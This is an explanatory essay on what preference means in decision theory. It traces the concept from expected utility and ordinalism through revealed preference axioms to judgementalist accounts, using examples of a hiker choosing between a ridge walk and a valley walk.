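# What it means to prefer one option to another in decision theory

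## Preferences, prospects and the basic vocabulary

Decision theory studies the reasoning behind choices, especially when the chooser cannot be sure of the results. Its basic notion is preference. An agent, usually a person but sometimes a group such as a committee, ranks the options open to her. Theorists use that ranking to derive numbers for how much she values each possible result (utilities) and how likely she thinks each one is (probabilities). They also derive a rule that combines these numbers, which is to prefer the option with the highest expected utility.

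The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the working definition that an agent prefers A to B when she considers A more desirable or more choice-worthy than B. Desirability is how good it would be, in the agent's view, for something to be true. Choice-worthiness is how strong the case is, all things considered, for choosing an option. The definition does not settle what makes it true that an agent prefers A to B. Some economists identify her preference with a pattern in her choices, while most philosophers think it is a judgement that explains those choices.

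### A relation between two things

A preference compares two options, whereas liking and desire concern one thing at a time. A hiker choosing between a ridge walk and a valley walk may like both and still prefer the ridge. She may dread both a soaking and a broken ankle, and prefer the soaking. The statement "she prefers the ridge" is incomplete without the alternative. Even a full list of the things she wants would not contain her preferences unless it also recorded how she compares them.

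A preference also belongs to somebody. A hiker can agree that the valley is the better walk, because it is safer and has rarer flowers, and still prefer the ridge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) therefore describes preferences as subjective comparative evaluations and distinguishes them from impersonal statements that one thing is better than another. Philosophers use the same symbols and much the same rules for "better than" and "preferred to", and the two relations do not seem to differ in their structural properties. So one cannot tell from the formal rules alone whether a ranking represents one person's preferences or a standard meant to hold for everyone.

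Formal treatments usually begin with weak preference. "A ≽ B" means that the agent ranks A at least as high as B. Given any two options, one can ask whether A ≽ B and whether B ≽ A, and the answers fix how the agent stands towards the pair:

| | B ≽ A holds | B ≽ A fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A ≽ B holds** | indifference, A ~ B | strict preference for A, A ≻ B |
| **A ≽ B fails** | strict preference for B, B ≻ A | preferential gap |

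The everyday word "prefers" corresponds to strict preference. Theorists start from the weak relation because it saves some work. If they started from strict preference and indifference, they would have to assume separately that nobody strictly prefers A to B and also B to A, that indifference holds in both directions, and that strict preference excludes indifference. The definitions in the table imply all three. They don't imply that the agent is indifferent between an option and itself. That also requires A ≽ A, which theorists either assume outright or derive from the stronger assumption that the agent can compare any two options.

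That stronger assumption, completeness, would leave the bottom right-hand cell of the table empty. Indifference and a preferential gap are easy to confuse, because in both cases the agent favours neither option. A hiker who is indifferent between two valley paths has compared them and ranked them equally. If a friend asks whether she would rather walk the ridge or spend the day with a sick uncle, and she ranks neither at least as high as the other, she has a preferential gap, meaning that she has no ranking of the pair.

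### Prospects and the hiker's table

The things an agent ranks are called prospects, or options. In most applications they are mutually exclusive. A hiker, for example, cannot spend Saturday both on the ridge and in the valley. A prospect differs from a simple object of desire in that its results may be uncertain. On the ridge, the hiker gets a view if the weather is fair and a soaking if a storm comes in. The valley is sheltered and gives her a pleasant walk either way.

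| | Fair weather | Storm |
|---|---|---|
| **Ridge** | view | soaking |
| **Valley** | pleasant walk | pleasant walk |

The rows are her options. The columns are states of the world, features of the situation that affect the result but that she does not control. Each cell holds an outcome, a way things may turn out, described in every respect that matters to her. This is why philosophers are wary of treating bundles of goods as the objects of preference, as economists often do. Whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she means to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture, so her preference is about what she will get out of the goods.

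Theorists have modelled prospects in different ways. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern treated a prospect as a lottery, a list of outcomes with a stated probability for each. If the forecast gives a 70 per cent chance of fair weather, the ridge is a 0.7 chance of the view and a 0.3 chance of the soaking. In 1954, Leonard Savage treated a prospect as an act, a function that assigns an outcome to every state, so the ridge is the top row of the table. In 1965, Richard Jeffrey treated a prospect as a proposition, something that may be true or false, so the hiker in effect compares the news that she walks the ridge with the news that she walks the valley.

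Suppose she ranks the view above the pleasant walk and the pleasant walk above the soaking. This does not yet tell her where to go. In fair weather the ridge gives the better outcome and in a storm the valley does. Her ranking of outcomes has to combine somehow with her opinion about the weather, and the orthodox theory has a formula for the combination. For an option f and states s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ, its expected utility is

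EU(f) = P(s₁) · u(f(s₁)) + P(s₂) · u(f(s₂)) + … + P(sₙ) · u(f(sₙ))

where P(s₁) is the probability of the first state, f(s₁) is the outcome that f yields in that state, and u is a utility function, an assignment of numbers to outcomes. Write p for the hiker's probability of fair weather, and assume that the weather does not depend on where she walks. Then

EU(ridge) = p · u(view) + (1 − p) · u(soaking)

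EU(valley) = u(pleasant walk)

and she should prefer the ridge if the first figure is the larger. The formula would be an easy place to begin if everyone knew what the numbers u(view) and u(soaking) stood for. Modern decision theory instead makes it a result to be derived from preferences, and the reason is largely historical.

### From pleasure to ranking, and back to magnitudes

The formula developed from an earlier one that averaged amounts of money, which Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, traces to Blaise Pascal's 1654 letters to Pierre Fermat about how to divide the stakes when a game of chance breaks off early. Pascal proposed giving each player the average of the possible winnings, weighted by their probabilities. As a general rule for valuing gambles, this can give implausible results. Suppose a lottery pays $1 with probability 1/2, $2 with probability 1/4, $4 with probability 1/8, and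 so on without end. Every prize adds 50 cents to the average, so the average is infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay a large sum to play. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed, as Gabriel Cramer had independently, that extra money brings less satisfaction the more one already has, and that people should average the satisfaction instead. Bernoulli took the utility of a person's total wealth to be its logarithm. For someone with no other money, the lottery then has the same utility as having two dollars.

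Bernoulli's logarithm repaired the rule but made it depend on a quantity of satisfaction that nobody had measured. The logarithm was the same for everyone and covered only wealth, so it gave no utility for other goods, such as a view.

Many economists assumed that people act in pursuit of pleasure and that the amount of pleasure in each alternative helps to explain what they do. On this view, a person prefers X to Y because X gives her more pleasure, or utility. In the usual account, William Stanley Jevons, Carl Menger and Léon Walras treated utility as measurable in a strong sense from about 1870. Bocconi University's *Were Jevons, Menger and Walras Really Cardinalists* reports that the historian Ivan Moscati has questioned this description. Around 1900, Vilfredo Pareto rejected explanations based on amounts of pleasure. He argued that no procedure existed for measuring pleasure accurately,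 so social scientists should confine themselves to the order in which people rank things.

*A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value* (Hicks and Allen, 1934) stressed Pareto's finding that a utility function determines how a person ranks every combination of goods, but that many different utility functions fit the same ranking. A set of numbers fits her conduct as long as it stays the same between combinations she is indifferent about and rises whenever she moves to one she prefers. Five positions in ascending order might carry the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, or 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, or 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, and nothing in her behaviour could favour one series over another.

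They also showed how much economics could do without measuring amounts of utility. Instead of using the extra utility of one more unit of a good, as earlier economists had, they asked how much of another good would just compensate a person for losing that unit. The answer depends only on how she ranks the options. Once the theory of value no longer relied on pleasure, it became what they called a "general logic of choice", and they expected it to extend to new fields, including the theory of risk.

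But a ranking of outcomes is not enough to guide choice under risk. Suppose the hiker thinks fair weather and a storm are equally likely. If the view, the pleasant walk and the soaking have utilities of 10, 9 and 0, the ridge has an expected utility of 5 and the valley 9, so she should take the valley. If the utilities are instead 10, 1 and 0, the order of the outcomes is the same, but the valley's expected utility falls to 1 and she should take the ridge. If the numbers convey only order, the recommendation depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers. Schwarz concludes in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* that if the ordinalists, who held that utility conveys only order, were right, the rule of maximising expected utility would be indefensible. Economists of the time also had other objections to the rule, and according to Moscati's *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*, few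 of them still supported it by the early 1940s.

Frank Ramsey had already seen in 1926 that how people rank uncertain prospects carries more information than how they rank sure things, which is what the ordinalists had looked at. If the hiker would give up a guaranteed pleasant walk for an even chance of the view or the soaking, she must value the walk well below the view. If she would refuse even when the chance of the view was nine in ten and the soaking was the only other outcome, she must value the walk almost as much as the view. Von Neumann and Morgenstern rediscovered the idea and used it to prove a representation theorem, a result showing that preferences meeting stated conditions can be described as maximising some numerical quantity, in this case expected utility.

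Older economists had started with amounts of pleasure and inferred what people would prefer. Von Neumann and Morgenstern brought magnitudes back by constructing numbers to fit people's preferences, so utility in their sense need not measure pleasure. A hiker who climbs a wet ridge because she promised to check on the sheep may have a high utility for that outcome even though she hates every minute of the climb.

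The ordinalist challenge came from a strict view of science, on which a statement without observable tests is meaningless. Hardly anyone defends that view today, but Schwarz argues that the challenge contained a sound point. A pencil is 19 centimetres or 7.48 inches long, and these figures are meaningful because they represent facts about the pencil that involve no numbers. Similarly, if the hiker's utility for the view is 10, some non-numerical fact about her must make that figure correct, relative to a chosen scale. Facts about what she prefers to what are the leading candidate.

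### What the theory is for

The same formula can serve as a standard for preferences or as a hypothesis about behaviour. In its normative use, decision theory concerns how an agent's preferences should fit together. It does not require the hiker to care about views, and it takes her opinion of the weather as given. Buchak compares it with logic, which can show that a set of beliefs is inconsistent without establishing whether each belief is well founded. If the hiker prefers the ridge to the valley, the valley to staying at home, and staying at home to the ridge, a decision theorist can fault the combination without judging the merits of any of the three options.

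The descriptive use, found mainly in psychology and economics, concerns what agents actually choose. If people's choices depart from expected utility, the descriptive theory is false to that extent. The normative theory may still be correct, because people can be irrational, but some departures look so reasonable on reflection that theorists have come to doubt the norm.

Buchak adds an interpretive use, in which an observer works back from what someone does to what she believes and wants. Ramsey's interest in 1926 was of this kind, since he wanted a way to measure degrees of belief. The interpreter assumes that the person roughly fits the theory and looks for the beliefs and desires that would make sense of her conduct as a whole. Someone who gets up at seven most mornings to run, but occasionally sleeps through her alarm, still counts as preferring to exercise in the morning. The fit has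 to be loose because if the interpreter had to invent a new desire to make every lapse rational, nobody could violate the theory, and it would no longer work as a standard.

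## Preference as a pattern of choice

Hicks and Allen had reduced utility to a ranking, but they still thought of the ranking as something in a person's mind that leads her to buy one thing rather than another. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to abandon that assumption too and "start anew" by "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Economists would begin with what people buy at which prices. Saying that someone prefers tea to coffee would describe her purchases and imply nothing about her state of mind.

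Samuelson started from purchases because they can be observed, whereas nobody could measure utility. Hicks and Allen's theory had consequences for demand, which is how much of each good a person buys at given prices and income. Samuelson hoped to derive the same consequences from conditions on the purchases themselves. Economists call this approach revealed preference theory. The name is a little misleading because, on the strictest version, there is no hidden preference for the choices to reveal.

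### Choice functions and the weak axiom

Later theorists generalized the idea from purchases to all choices. A menu is the set of options open to an agent on some occasion. A choice function C assigns to each menu A the set C(A) of options she would choose from it. C(A) contains at least one option and may contain several. If the hiker would take either of two valley paths but not the ridge, C(A) contains both paths.

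One can then define preference by choice, so that X ≽ Y if she chooses X from some menu that also contains Y. Every choice function yields some relation in this way, even that of a person who picks at random. The relation is an orderly ranking only if her choices from different menus are consistent with each other, and two conditions define this consistency.

- **Property α (alpha):** if she chooses X from a menu, she also chooses X from any smaller menu, drawn from the first, that still contains X. In symbols, if X ∈ B ⊆ A and X ∈ C(A), then X ∈ C(B).
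- **Property β (beta):** if she chooses both X and Y from a menu, then from any larger menu that includes it she chooses both or neither. In symbols, if X, Y ∈ C(B) and B ⊆ A, then X ∈ C(A) exactly when Y ∈ C(A).

Races satisfy both conditions. The fastest runner in a country is also the fastest in her town, and if two runners tie for first in the town, either both are the fastest in the country or neither is.

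The weak axiom of revealed preference reduces this to a single condition. If menus A and B both contain X and Y, and she chooses X from A and Y from B, then X must also be among her choices from B. She can't choose X when Y is available and then reject X in favor of Y on another menu.

Amartya Sen showed in 1971 that the weak axiom is equivalent to α and β together. To see that the weak axiom implies α, suppose she chooses X from a menu A, and X also belongs to a smaller menu B inside A. Let Y be an option she chooses from B. Both menus contain X and Y, so by the weak axiom she chooses X from B, as α requires. For β, suppose she chooses both X and Y from B and also chooses Y from A. The weak axiom then implies that she chooses X from A too.

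Together, α and β imply the weak axiom. Suppose she chooses X from A and Y from B, and both menus contain both options. By α, she chooses both X and Y from the menu that contains only those two. Since she chooses Y from B, β then implies that she also chooses X from B, as the weak axiom requires. This argument requires C to be defined on the two-option menu. It always is if C is defined on every menu of two or three options, which is the condition under which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Preferences* states the result.

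Given that coverage, an agent who satisfies the weak axiom always chooses the top of a complete and transitive ranking. A weaker demand is that some relation between pairs of options account for her choices. Sen proved, as Brandt and Harrenstein (2009) report in *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability*, that her choices meet this demand exactly when they satisfy α and a property γ (gamma), which requires that an option she chooses from each of several menus is also one she chooses from all of them combined. For example, the hiker may have three paths to choose from, short, middling and long. She likes short paths but does not notice the difference between the short and the middling, or between the middling and the long. She would take either path from each of those pairs, but given the short and the long she takes the short. From all three she would take the short or the middling. Her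 choices satisfy α and γ but violate β, because she would take either the middling or the long path when those are the only two, but only the middling remains a possible choice when the short one is added. A relation between pairs explains all her choices, but her indifference is not transitive.

### Prices, budgets and cycles

A shopper's menu is the set of all bundles of goods she can afford. An economist infers it from the prices and her total spending, and counts the bundle she bought as weakly preferred to every bundle that would have cost the same or less. For a buyer of bread and cheese, (1, 2) stands for one loaf and two cheeses.

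| Prices of bread and cheese | Cost of (1, 2) | Cost of (2, 1) | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 5 | 4 | (1, 2) |
| 2 and 1 | 4 | 5 | (2, 1) |

On each occasion she could have bought the other bundle and had money left over. She chose (1, 2) over (2, 1) in the top row and (2, 1) over (1, 2) in the bottom row, so she violates the weak axiom. Indifference between the bundles can't explain her choices if she likes more food better than less, because at the top-row prices the 5 she spent would have bought (2, 1) and an extra loaf.

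The violation could have several causes. Her tastes may have changed between the two visits, or she may have misread a label. Perhaps she treats a high price as a sign of quality, since on each visit she bought more of whichever good was more expensive.

With more than two goods, a buyer's choices can satisfy the weak axiom and still reveal preferences that form a cycle. In this example, she has 2 to spend on each visit and buys one bag of grain.

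| Price of rice | Price of oats | Price of barley | She buys | She could have bought | She could not afford |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | rice | oats | barley |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | oats | barley | rice |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | barley | rice | oats |

No two rows conflict. When she buys oats she cannot afford rice, so she does not reverse her earlier choice of rice over oats. But together the rows put rice above oats, oats above barley and barley above rice. Hendrik Houthakker's strong axiom, from 1950, excludes such cycles, however long. The weak axiom would be enough if an observer could offer her any two or three of the bags, because whatever she took from all three would break it. Economists can rarely choose what to offer. They see only the budgets that people happen to face, and there the strong axiom excludes cycles that the weak axiom allows.

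The strong axiom also completed Samuelson's programme. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck 2024) recounts that the weak axiom yields most, but not all, of what ordinal utility theory implies about demand. One missing implication was a symmetry between goods. If a buyer receives just enough money to make up for any price rise, a small rise in the price of tea changes her demand for coffee by as much as an equal rise in the price of coffee changes her demand for tea. Samuelson wrote in 1938 that he could not see that this omission was an important problem. Houthakker derived the symmetry from the strong axiom and showed that anyone whose demand satisfies the axiom buys as if she were maximising a utility function. Samuelson then said that he had always wanted the full set of implications.

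Houthakker's proof concerned a buyer's response to every possible price, which nobody ever observes. In 1967, Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of purchases. One bundle is directly revealed preferred to another if the buyer chose it when the other cost no more. Afriat's theorem, in its modern form, is that some utility function that rises with the quantity of goods accounts for the whole list if and only if, whenever a chain of these preferences leads from X to Y, the buyer never bought Y when X was strictly cheaper. If any such function fits, then a continuous and concave one fits too, so no finite list of purchases can refute those two assumptions.

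The bread-and-cheese buyer would have passed if she had bought the bundles the other way round, taking (2, 1) in the top row and (1, 2) in the bottom row and spending 4 each time. Writing b for loaves and c for cheeses, Afriat's method then yields the function

u(b, c) = the smaller of b + 2c − 4 and 2b + c − 4

Both bundles score 0. With 4 to spend at the top-row prices, b + 2c cannot exceed 4, so no bundle she can afford scores above 0. The same holds for 2b + c at the bottom-row prices. Each purchase therefore has the highest score under u that she could afford.

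Critics have complained that such tests are uninformative because purchases that pass give only loose predictions of demand at new prices, and purchases that fail do not show how tastes have shifted. The economist Richard Blundell, in a lecture for the IFS, a British research institute, argues that newer methods answer both complaints by giving tight bounds on how demand will respond to a price or tax change and a way to describe changing tastes.

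### From a method to a claim about preference

This mathematics does not settle what a preference is. Beck separates it from two philosophical claims that often accompany it. The first is that choices are the only evidence economists should consider. The second is that preferences, at least in economics, are nothing more than patterns in choice. The second claim need only apply to economics, so an economist who accepts it can still mean to report her state of mind when she tells a waiter that she prefers red wine, as long as she uses the word differently at work.

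Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer gave the best-known modern defence of restricting the evidence to choices in their 2008 essay "The Case for Mindless Economics". They argued that economists can use choices to test any new predictions about choice that a theory inspired by psychology makes. If the theory makes none, they said, its psychology adds nothing, because an economic theory's only content is its testable implications.

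In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2012) reject this case. On the mentalist view they contrast with it, preferences and beliefs are as real as electrons, which nobody observes directly either. Physicists accept electrons because of what electrons explain, and they do not equate an electron with the instrument readings that are evidence for it. Gul and Pesendorfer's dilemma also omits a use for psychological evidence. Even if economists cared only about predicting choices, an interview might help them predict a choice that nobody has yet made.

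### Choices depend on beliefs

The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that choices result from beliefs as well as preferences, so nobody can infer preferences from choices alone. In the hiker example, suppose two people both give the view a utility of 10 and the soaking 0, and both choose the valley. The optimist thinks the chance of fair weather is 0.8, so the ridge is worth 8 to her, but she values the valley walk at 9. The pessimist thinks the chance is 0.2, so the ridge is worth 2, and values the valley walk at 3. An observer could not tell them apart by this choice. If a forecaster persuades both of them that the chance is 0.5, the ridge is worth 5 to each, so the optimist stays in the valley and the pessimist climbs the ridge.

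A choice based on a mistake can also fail to reveal what a person prefers. Someone who swallows a spoonful of wasabi thinking it is avocado has not shown a preference for wasabi.

Clarke, in *Functionalism and the Role of Psychology in Economics*, replies that the objection relies on an ambiguity in the word "choice". It might mean that a person's body moves so that one thing happens rather than another, or that she acts intentionally, knowing what will result. The wasabi eater chose wasabi only in the bodily sense, so her mistake is not a counterexample to economic models if they are about intentional choice. Clarke accepts that intention and knowledge are psychological notions, but argues that an economist can use them to say what a choice is without studying the mental processes behind it.

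This deals with mistakes, but the hikers are uncertain, not mistaken. *In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma 2020) allows for such cases by letting beliefs enter only into the description of the options. As Beck reports it, Thoma's proposal requires the description to match what the agent believes about her options, as long as those beliefs are consistent, and to include any feature whose perceived presence or absence would change her choice. The optimist then chose a sure walk over a 0.8 chance of the view, and the pessimist chose a sure walk over a 0.2 chance of it, so they made different choices. Preference is still a pattern in choices between options described in this way.

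Hausman replies that choices would no longer be observable if, as Thoma proposes, a person's menu consisted of the options they believe they have. Suppose two people walk into the same pizzeria, one because she likes it better than its rival and the other because he wrongly thinks the rival is closed. On Thoma's proposal they chose from different menus, but an observer could not tell this by watching them go in. To find out what the man believes, the observer would normally have to assume something about what he wants.

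Beck objects to the requirement to include every feature that would change the choice. He argues that these features change the choice because the agent's preferences or motives respond to them, so Thoma is using information about motives without calling it that. This objection seems weaker than Hausman's answer. An observer can discover that a feature matters by varying it and seeing whether the choice changes, without knowing why it matters. Thoma could agree that this is information about preferences, since she holds that preferences are patterns of this kind. The agent's beliefs are harder to infer from behaviour alone, and she needs them before she can say what the agent chose.

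### Preferences without choices, and choices without preferences

The hiker prefers fair weather to a storm, but she will never choose the weather. Voters have preferences about who wins an election, but each chooses only how to mark a ballot. Game theory depends on such preferences about outcomes that a person does not choose. A player who moves first has to consider how she ranks the outcomes her opponent will select from.

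Defining preference by the choices a person has actually made gives wrong results even in ordinary cases. Someone may never have had to choose between bran flakes and toast. If preferring toast means having at some time chosen it over bran flakes, she has no preference between them. If it means never having taken bran flakes when toast was available, she prefers each to the other.

Defenders of revealed preference therefore appeal to what a person would choose. This works for the breakfast example. Hausman objects that a hypothetical choice is only a prediction, and that the prediction rests on something true of the person now, a disposition to take the toast if she believed that both options were available. Because this disposition depends on belief, he counts it as a mental state. Thoma could reply that a disposition to behave is still a fact about behaviour, and the disagreement is then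 nearly one of terminology.

Hypothetical choice also has a problem with outcomes that choosing would change. A father may strongly prefer that his daughter win her race, yet refuse to fix the result even if he could. His refusal does not show that he is indifferent to her winning. A choice that matched his preference would have to bring about a fair victory without interfering in the race, and it is doubtful that such a choice is possible.

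People can also choose an option without strictly preferring it. A hiker who is indifferent between two valley paths still has to take one of them, and an observer who equates choice with strict preference will wrongly conclude that she prefers the path she took. The choice function can represent her indifference, since C(A) can contain both paths, but on any one day the observer sees her take only one.

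Watching her choose repeatedly helps. If she sometimes takes the left path and sometimes the right, both presumably belong to C(A). But she could be indifferent between them or have a preferential gap, meaning that she does not rank them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a test in which the observer adds a small reward to one option and offers the choice again. If she now always takes the rewarded option, she was indifferent, and if she still might take either, she had no ranking. The test assumes that the observer already knows she values the reward, and it cannot rule out a very slight initial preference that the reward outweighed. A defender can fairly answer that all measurement has limited precision. But the evidence then consists of many choices and an assumption about her tastes, not a single choice.

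### Menus that change the choice

Sen, who did much to develop the mathematics of choice functions, also devised examples in which sensible people violate α. A polite guest takes nothing from a fruit bowl with one apple in it because he does not want to take the last one. If the bowl had held two apples, he would have taken one. In another example, a visitor would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea rather than go home, but she goes home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine.

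The guest chooses apple 1 from {nothing, apple 1, apple 2} but rejects it from {nothing, apple 1}. The visitor likewise chooses to go home from the larger menu but not from the smaller one. Both patterns violate α. Definitions of preference that agree for consistent choosers give different results for the guest. If preference is defined by choices from two-option menus, he prefers taking nothing to taking apple 1. If it is defined by every case in which he took one option and left another, he strictly prefers each to the other. If choosing X from any menu containing Y is enough for weak preference, he is indifferent. None of these definitions describes him well, because he wants an apple but does not want to seem greedy.

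Manners make the meaning of the guest's act depend on what he leaves in the bowl, whereas the visitor treats the menu as evidence, because the offer of cocaine changes her opinion of the host and of how the afternoon is likely to go. Her case is therefore similar to the objection from belief, and Thoma's proposal covers it in the same way. The usual reply to both examples is to describe the options more finely, so that taking the last apple and taking one of two are different options. Choices then satisfy α again, but an observer who can split options as finely as he likes could make any choices satisfy it.

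### Can a pattern of choices explain a choice?

If preferring the valley means choosing it, then "she chose the valley because she preferred it" means that she chose it because she chose it. Economists do seem to cite preferences as causes of choices, but under this definition they could not be causes, because a choice cannot cause itself.

Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that this objection relies on a view of explanation that revealed preference theorists should reject in favour of unificationism. Unificationists hold that scientists explain facts by bringing many of them under a few general patterns. On this view, we explain the hiker's choice of the valley by showing that it follows from the same ranking as her other choices. The ranking is more informative than a restatement of that choice because it covers the others too.

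Other defences keep the causal language. On a widely held account, one thing causes another if an intervention on the first would change the second. Beck considers someone who picks coffee over tea. Offered a ticket that wins coffee if a coin lands heads and another that wins tea if it lands heads, she picks the coffee ticket. If preferences are choices and one preference causes another, then changing her choice of drink should change her choice of ticket. But if some mishap made her hand close on the tea, and nothing else changed, she would still take the coffee ticket, because both choices come from whatever inclined her towards coffee, and that would still be there.

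Vredenburgh also suggests treating a preference as a set of facts about what a person would choose in different circumstances, so that the circumstances are the causes. Beck replies with an example from the philosopher Francesco Guala. Neither Tony nor Vince gives money towards a Christmas fair. Tony believes that none of the neighbours will contribute and is sorry that there will be no fair, whereas Vince hates Christmas fairs. A theorist of revealed preference can count expectations among the circumstances and predict that only Tony would give if his neighbours began to. She has more trouble explaining why Tony's regret is evidence for that prediction before anyone's behaviour has changed. The connection is obvious if the regret and the refusal both stem from how Tony ranks the possibilities. This seems to be Beck's best argument, and it is also an objection to Gul and Pesendorfer, because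 evidence that is not about choices helps to predict a choice.

Thoma, in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, doubts that the mental states in question exist in the form the models need. In her example, as Beck retells it, a woman drinks coffee on an ordinary day because she likes the taste, and tea on another day to keep calm for an important meeting. A consistent ranking has to compare coffee without a meeting to tea without a meeting, and so on for every circumstance that might affect her. But on the ordinary day she just wanted coffee and didn't think about meetings. Thoma concludes that economists should read the ranking as a summary of choices.

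Beck replies that the preference could be the whole mechanism, conscious or not, that leads the woman to choose coffee on some days and tea on others. Someone who observed her only on ordinary days might conclude that she always ranks coffee above tea. That ranking would fit every observed choice but still be wrong about the mechanism. The example works against a theorist who considers only actual choices. A theorist who also considers what she would choose before a meeting can reject the ranking on that basis, without mentioning mechanisms.

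Clarke turns this into a general challenge. Beck's reply relies on functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever inner state plays a certain causal role. Suppose that in a model, a woman's upbringing and her menu determine her utilities and probabilities, which in turn determine what she chooses. Upbringing and menus can affect her choices only through some state of her brain, so one can always label the brain states that result from a given upbringing as her having a particular utility. The model then has little content beyond the claim that she will make a certain choice given this upbringing and this menu. To give it more content, functionalists would have to restrict what counts as a real inner variable, for example by requiring that utilities sit in one region of the brain. But that would be a risky guess about anatomy, which functionalists wanted to avoid. Clarke only sketches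 how the argument would extend to models in which utilities have effects besides choices, such as disappointment or Tony's regret.

### Economics and the theory of rational choice

How much these objections matter to an economist depends on what she is studying. Models of consumer demand usually assume that buyers know what is on sale, so the models can leave beliefs out, and they rank only things a person could buy. Samuelson's approach was designed for this work and still suits it. In the study of insurance, elections, games or social norms, beliefs vary from person to person and people care about results that they do not choose. The objections from belief and from unchoosable outcomes therefore apply to any version that uses only observed choices. Thoma's version avoids the worst of them by including beliefs. But once an economist has to know what an insurance buyer thinks about the risk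 of fire, it is reasonable to ask the buyer, and this largely gives up the rule that only choices count as evidence. The objection about explanation matters to the extent that economists want to identify causes. Vredenburgh's answer is adequate if they want compact descriptions that still apply when prices change.

Identifying preference with choice is a bigger problem for a theory of how people ought to choose. If preferring the valley just is choosing it, a hiker at a fork who wants to act on her preferences will prefer whichever way she turns, and her choice can count as a mistake only if it conflicts with her other choices. But a hiker who prefers the valley may turn towards the ridge out of habit, and that choice is a mistake on its own. A defender can say that her preference is what she would choose when calm and attentive. That seems right, but the defender then needs a reason to trust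 those choices over the absent-minded ones. The obvious reason is that her calm choices better match how she ranks the two walks, which makes the ranking distinct from the choices.

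## Preference as a judgement or a state of mind

If the hiker can prefer the valley and still turn towards the ridge out of habit, her preference must be something other than the turn. Philosophers disagree about what it is. It might be her judgement about which walk is better, or whatever inner state moves her, whether or not she has made such a judgement. Some think it is a disposition that a creature without a mind could also have. Others think she has whatever preferences would make the best sense of her behaviour as a whole.

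### Total and partial preferences

Someone may say she would prefer to stay at home but has promised to help a neighbour move house. She is reporting a partial preference, which ranks the options in only one respect, here her own comfort. If she ranks helping above staying at home when she takes everything she cares about into account, including the promise, she has a total preference for helping. The hiker also has partial preferences, since she ranks the ridge higher for its views and the valley higher for safety. Her total preference is her overall ranking of the two walks.

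Hausman argued in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012) that preferences in economics are total comparative evaluations. He inferred this from how economists use preferences in their models, which predict a person's choice from what is possible for her, what she believes and what she prefers. Suppose she would stay at home if she had not promised to go out. The promise may change neither her possibilities nor her beliefs about them, so it must affect her choice through her preferences. An economist who left the promise out of her preferences would wrongly predict that she stays at home.

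Angner (2018), in *What Preferences Really Are*, denies that economists regard preferences as the product of exhaustive evaluation, or that they should. As Moscati (2021) reports the objection in *On the recent philosophy of decision theory*, economists' work gives little sign that they do. They seem closer to treating preferences as simple desires with no reasoning behind them. Hausman himself had said that a complete ranking of everything a person might choose would be a remarkable intellectual achievement.

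Hausman has since replied that he never thought people achieved a complete ranking. It is an idealisation, and a fair approximation when, for example, a car buyer has narrowed her search to a few models. By "total" he means complete rather than carefully considered, so a total ranking may rest on a whim and fall apart when she thinks again. By "evaluation" he means only a ranking that influences choice. This answers Angner, but it makes the account less substantive. In 2012 Hausman said that preferences resemble judgements more than desires do, and a ranking that merely influences choice need not resemble a judgement.

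Angner also concludes that economics needs no explicit definition of preference, although he thinks Hausman's account is useful as a model of the theory. Instead, the formal conditions and how economists use them can fix what the word means. Geometry similarly relies on axioms about points and lines, with no further account of what a point is. This approach works well while economists agree on how to apply the theory. It helps little if they disagree about whether a smoker who wants to quit prefers to smoke, because one economist can cite what she buys and the other what she thinks is best.

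### Judgements of desirability

In *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017), the philosopher Richard Bradley takes the point of view of the person deciding rather than that of an economist predicting her choice. A hiker wondering which walk to take is trying to work out which is better, and she could get it wrong, so she is doing more than finding out how much she wants each one. Bradley therefore takes her preference to be an all-things-considered judgement that one prospect is more desirable than another as something to choose. He allows that an observer explaining her behaviour may use "preference" more loosely, to mean the relative strength of her desires.

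This view, judgementalism, also holds that comparative judgements are more basic than numerical ones, since people can often say which of two walks is better without being able to say by how much. It also holds that only preferences directly constrain choice. A rational agent chooses an option she ranks highest, and otherwise she only has to keep her rankings consistent with one another and with her opinions about what is likely.

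Bradley argues that preferences are judgements, which can be consistent or inconsistent, and so cannot be choices. Bradley also denies that they are facts about what is really best for the agent. If the hiker has a mistaken view of what makes a day worthwhile, rationality can only require her to do the best she can by the judgements she has, not to act on the correct view. This argument relies on internalism about rationality, the view that two people in the same state of mind are subject to the same rational requirements.

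Bradley holds that utilities measure something in the agent that comes in degrees. But if the agent's judgements are conscious and purely comparative, she may have made no judgement of degree for utilities to measure. Thoma suggests that a judgementalist should treat utilities as a convenient summary of the comparisons.

Thoma mainly objects that internalism does not support the claim that only preferences constrain choice. Before the hiker can consult her ranking of prospects, she has to decide what to include in them. Suppose she believes rain is likely and cares about getting wet, but leaves the weather out when she considers whether to take an umbrella. She chooses badly even if she follows her ranking exactly, because she set up the problem wrongly. A judgementalist might say that the weather is relevant because including it would change her ranking. But she could find that out only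 by ranking the more detailed prospects, and people leave features out to save that work. Thoma concludes that people have separate attitudes about which features matter, and that these attitudes also constrain what they may rationally choose.

Her second example is a buyer who finds mahogany beautiful in a boat. In Bradley's theory the objects of preference are propositions, and "I own a mahogany boat" can be true in many ways, including ones where the boat leaks or has bankrupted her. If those are the most likely ways, she may think it undesirable for the proposition to be true and still count the mahogany in favour of the boat in front of her. She is then relying on a partial attitude to one feature of the boat, rather than an attitude to a prospect, which takes in everything. The buyer's total judgement rests on partial attitudes that the formal theory does not contain.

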